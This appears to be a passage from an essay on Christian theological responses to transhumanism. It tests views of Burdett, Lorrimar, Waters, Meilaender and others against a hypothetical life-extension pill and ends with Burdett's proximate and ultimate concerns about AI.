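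Burdett and Lorrimar don't discuss such a drug, but their principles would permit it. The woman would still be a creature who depended on God, and would still die. She could not say that she needed the pill to live well, and fifty more years would bring her no closer to the resurrection. Her motive would matter too. Wanting to keep caring for a disabled son is a better reason than being unable to face the thought of death, an attitude Burdett warns against in his later research.

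This leaves open who should get the pill. If it cost £300,000, rich families would keep their money and influence for another half-century while their cleaners died at eighty. Burdett and Lorrimar do not say whether the state should pay for it, whether an employer could insist on it, or whether malaria should come first. Kass considers unequal access but sets it aside because he thinks the main question is whether the thing on offer is good. That reasoning works against him here, because if the extra years are good for the person who has them, as he comes close to admitting, it matters a great deal who can afford them. He also foresees that something many people use may become compulsory in practice.

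Burdett and Lorrimar have the beginnings of an answer, because they believe that creatures depend on one another as well as on God. A Christian could argue from this that people who owe so much to others should not keep fifty years of health to themselves, but Burdett and Lorrimar do not make that argument in the article. Burdett's 2015 book would not help much either, since he says in its introduction that he is more interested in how people imagine technology than in ethical rules for it.

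### Christians who want more, and Christians who want less

Philip Hefner, a theologian who describes human beings as co-creators with God, would probably welcome the pill. He writes that transhumanism "partners" with God in the "editing and revision" of human biology. The Christian Transhumanist Association is similarly hopeful. In *A Christian Transhumanist Confession*, on the association's website, Strom writes that God made human beings to take part in his continuing creation, and that science and technology can be part of God's work of renewal.

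Burdett and Lorrimar complain that the association tends to praise people's creative powers at the expense of the goodness they already have. That may be true of its emphasis, but Strom also writes that Jesus came to reverse the effects of sin and death and will one day renew the whole cosmos. This is adventus, and it leaves the final act to God, as Burdett does. The remaining disagreement is about how much people can contribute before then, and Burdett and Lorrimar themselves say that God's action and human action do not compete.

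Brent Waters would be much more reluctant. He thinks birth and mortality are distinctive features of being a creature that people ought to keep, and that human beings flourish because of their limits. According to Baker-Hytch's outline of the debate, *Transhumanism* (2023), Waters charges that transhumanists have a "survivalist anthropology", which could damage relations between generations. The deputy who waits until ninety illustrates this worry. But the pill does not abolish mortality, and clean water and vaccines have already added decades to the average life. Waters would need to explain why another fifty years would be different.

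Celia Deane-Drummond's objection is strongest against uploading. In her view, people are related to other creatures through their bodies, so a mind in a computer would lose those relations along with its body. The pill would not have this effect, since a woman who took it could still keep a dog or plant an orchard. Deane-Drummond also argues that transhumanists mistake good features of creaturely life for problems. That could apply to ageing, but she would have to show what is good about its effects, such as arthritis.

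Meilaender reached almost the same verdict four years before Burdett and Lorrimar, but he gives more guidance. He would not reject every enhancement, and he agrees with Song that Christians needn't embrace human limits "without a murmur of protest". But he advises caution, partly because the redeemed will be content with what they have, and he thinks people should start practising contentment now. On this view, the woman with the pill could ask herself whether fifty more years would satisfy her, or whether she would want another fifty after that.

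### Is the real dispute about God?

Christian readers have had milder doubts about Burdett's position. Eppinette welcomes the 2015 book as a distinctly Christian response to transhumanism, but warns that it isn't always easy to read. He expects some readers to be surprised or disappointed that Burdett relies on the theologian Eberhard Jüngel, whose God Eppinette considers very weak, though he notes that Burdett criticises and tries to correct this weakness. God's strength matters here because adventus is only as reliable as God's power to keep his promises.

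Villegas raises a more basic objection. He compares transhumanist ideas of digital immortality with the theology of Moltmann and Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, and concludes that the real conflict is over supernaturalism, or how far God intervenes in and directs history. Transhumanists could therefore find common ground with Christian naturalists, who doubt that God intervenes in this way. If Villegas is right, Burdett's contrast between two kinds of future will persuade only people who already expect God to act.

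He is right about the resurrection. Someone who believes that nothing acts on the world from outside will expect no adventus and will find it strange to criticise futurum. But belief in the supernatural doesn't determine whether someone should take the pill. Strom, who believes that God will renew the cosmos, is enthusiastic about technology, while Waters, who believes in the resurrection, wants to preserve human limits. Fukuyama objects to enhancement for political reasons that an atheist could share. The three of them disagree about what makes a human life good and what the strong owe to the weak, and they would still have to settle those questions if they agreed about God.

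In *Proximate and Ultimate Concerns in Christian Ethical Responses to Artificial Intelligence*, Burdett (2023) asks churches to attend to two sets of questions about AI. Proximate concerns, such as fairness, accountability, sustainability and transparency, are about the present or very near future. Ultimate concerns include human uniqueness, deep changes in society and personal character, and the place AI might have in God's purposes. He warns that churches which focus too narrowly on one set often obscure their whole witness. By this standard, the online extracts from his earlier booklet are lopsided, because they deal with the image of God, sin and final glory but not with what an implant costs or who is responsible when it fails. A churchgoer whose employer offers her a brain implant next year would also need to know who owns the recordings and who will pay to have the implant removed.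 The booklet's chapter on ethics, which the extracts leave out, may cover such matters.
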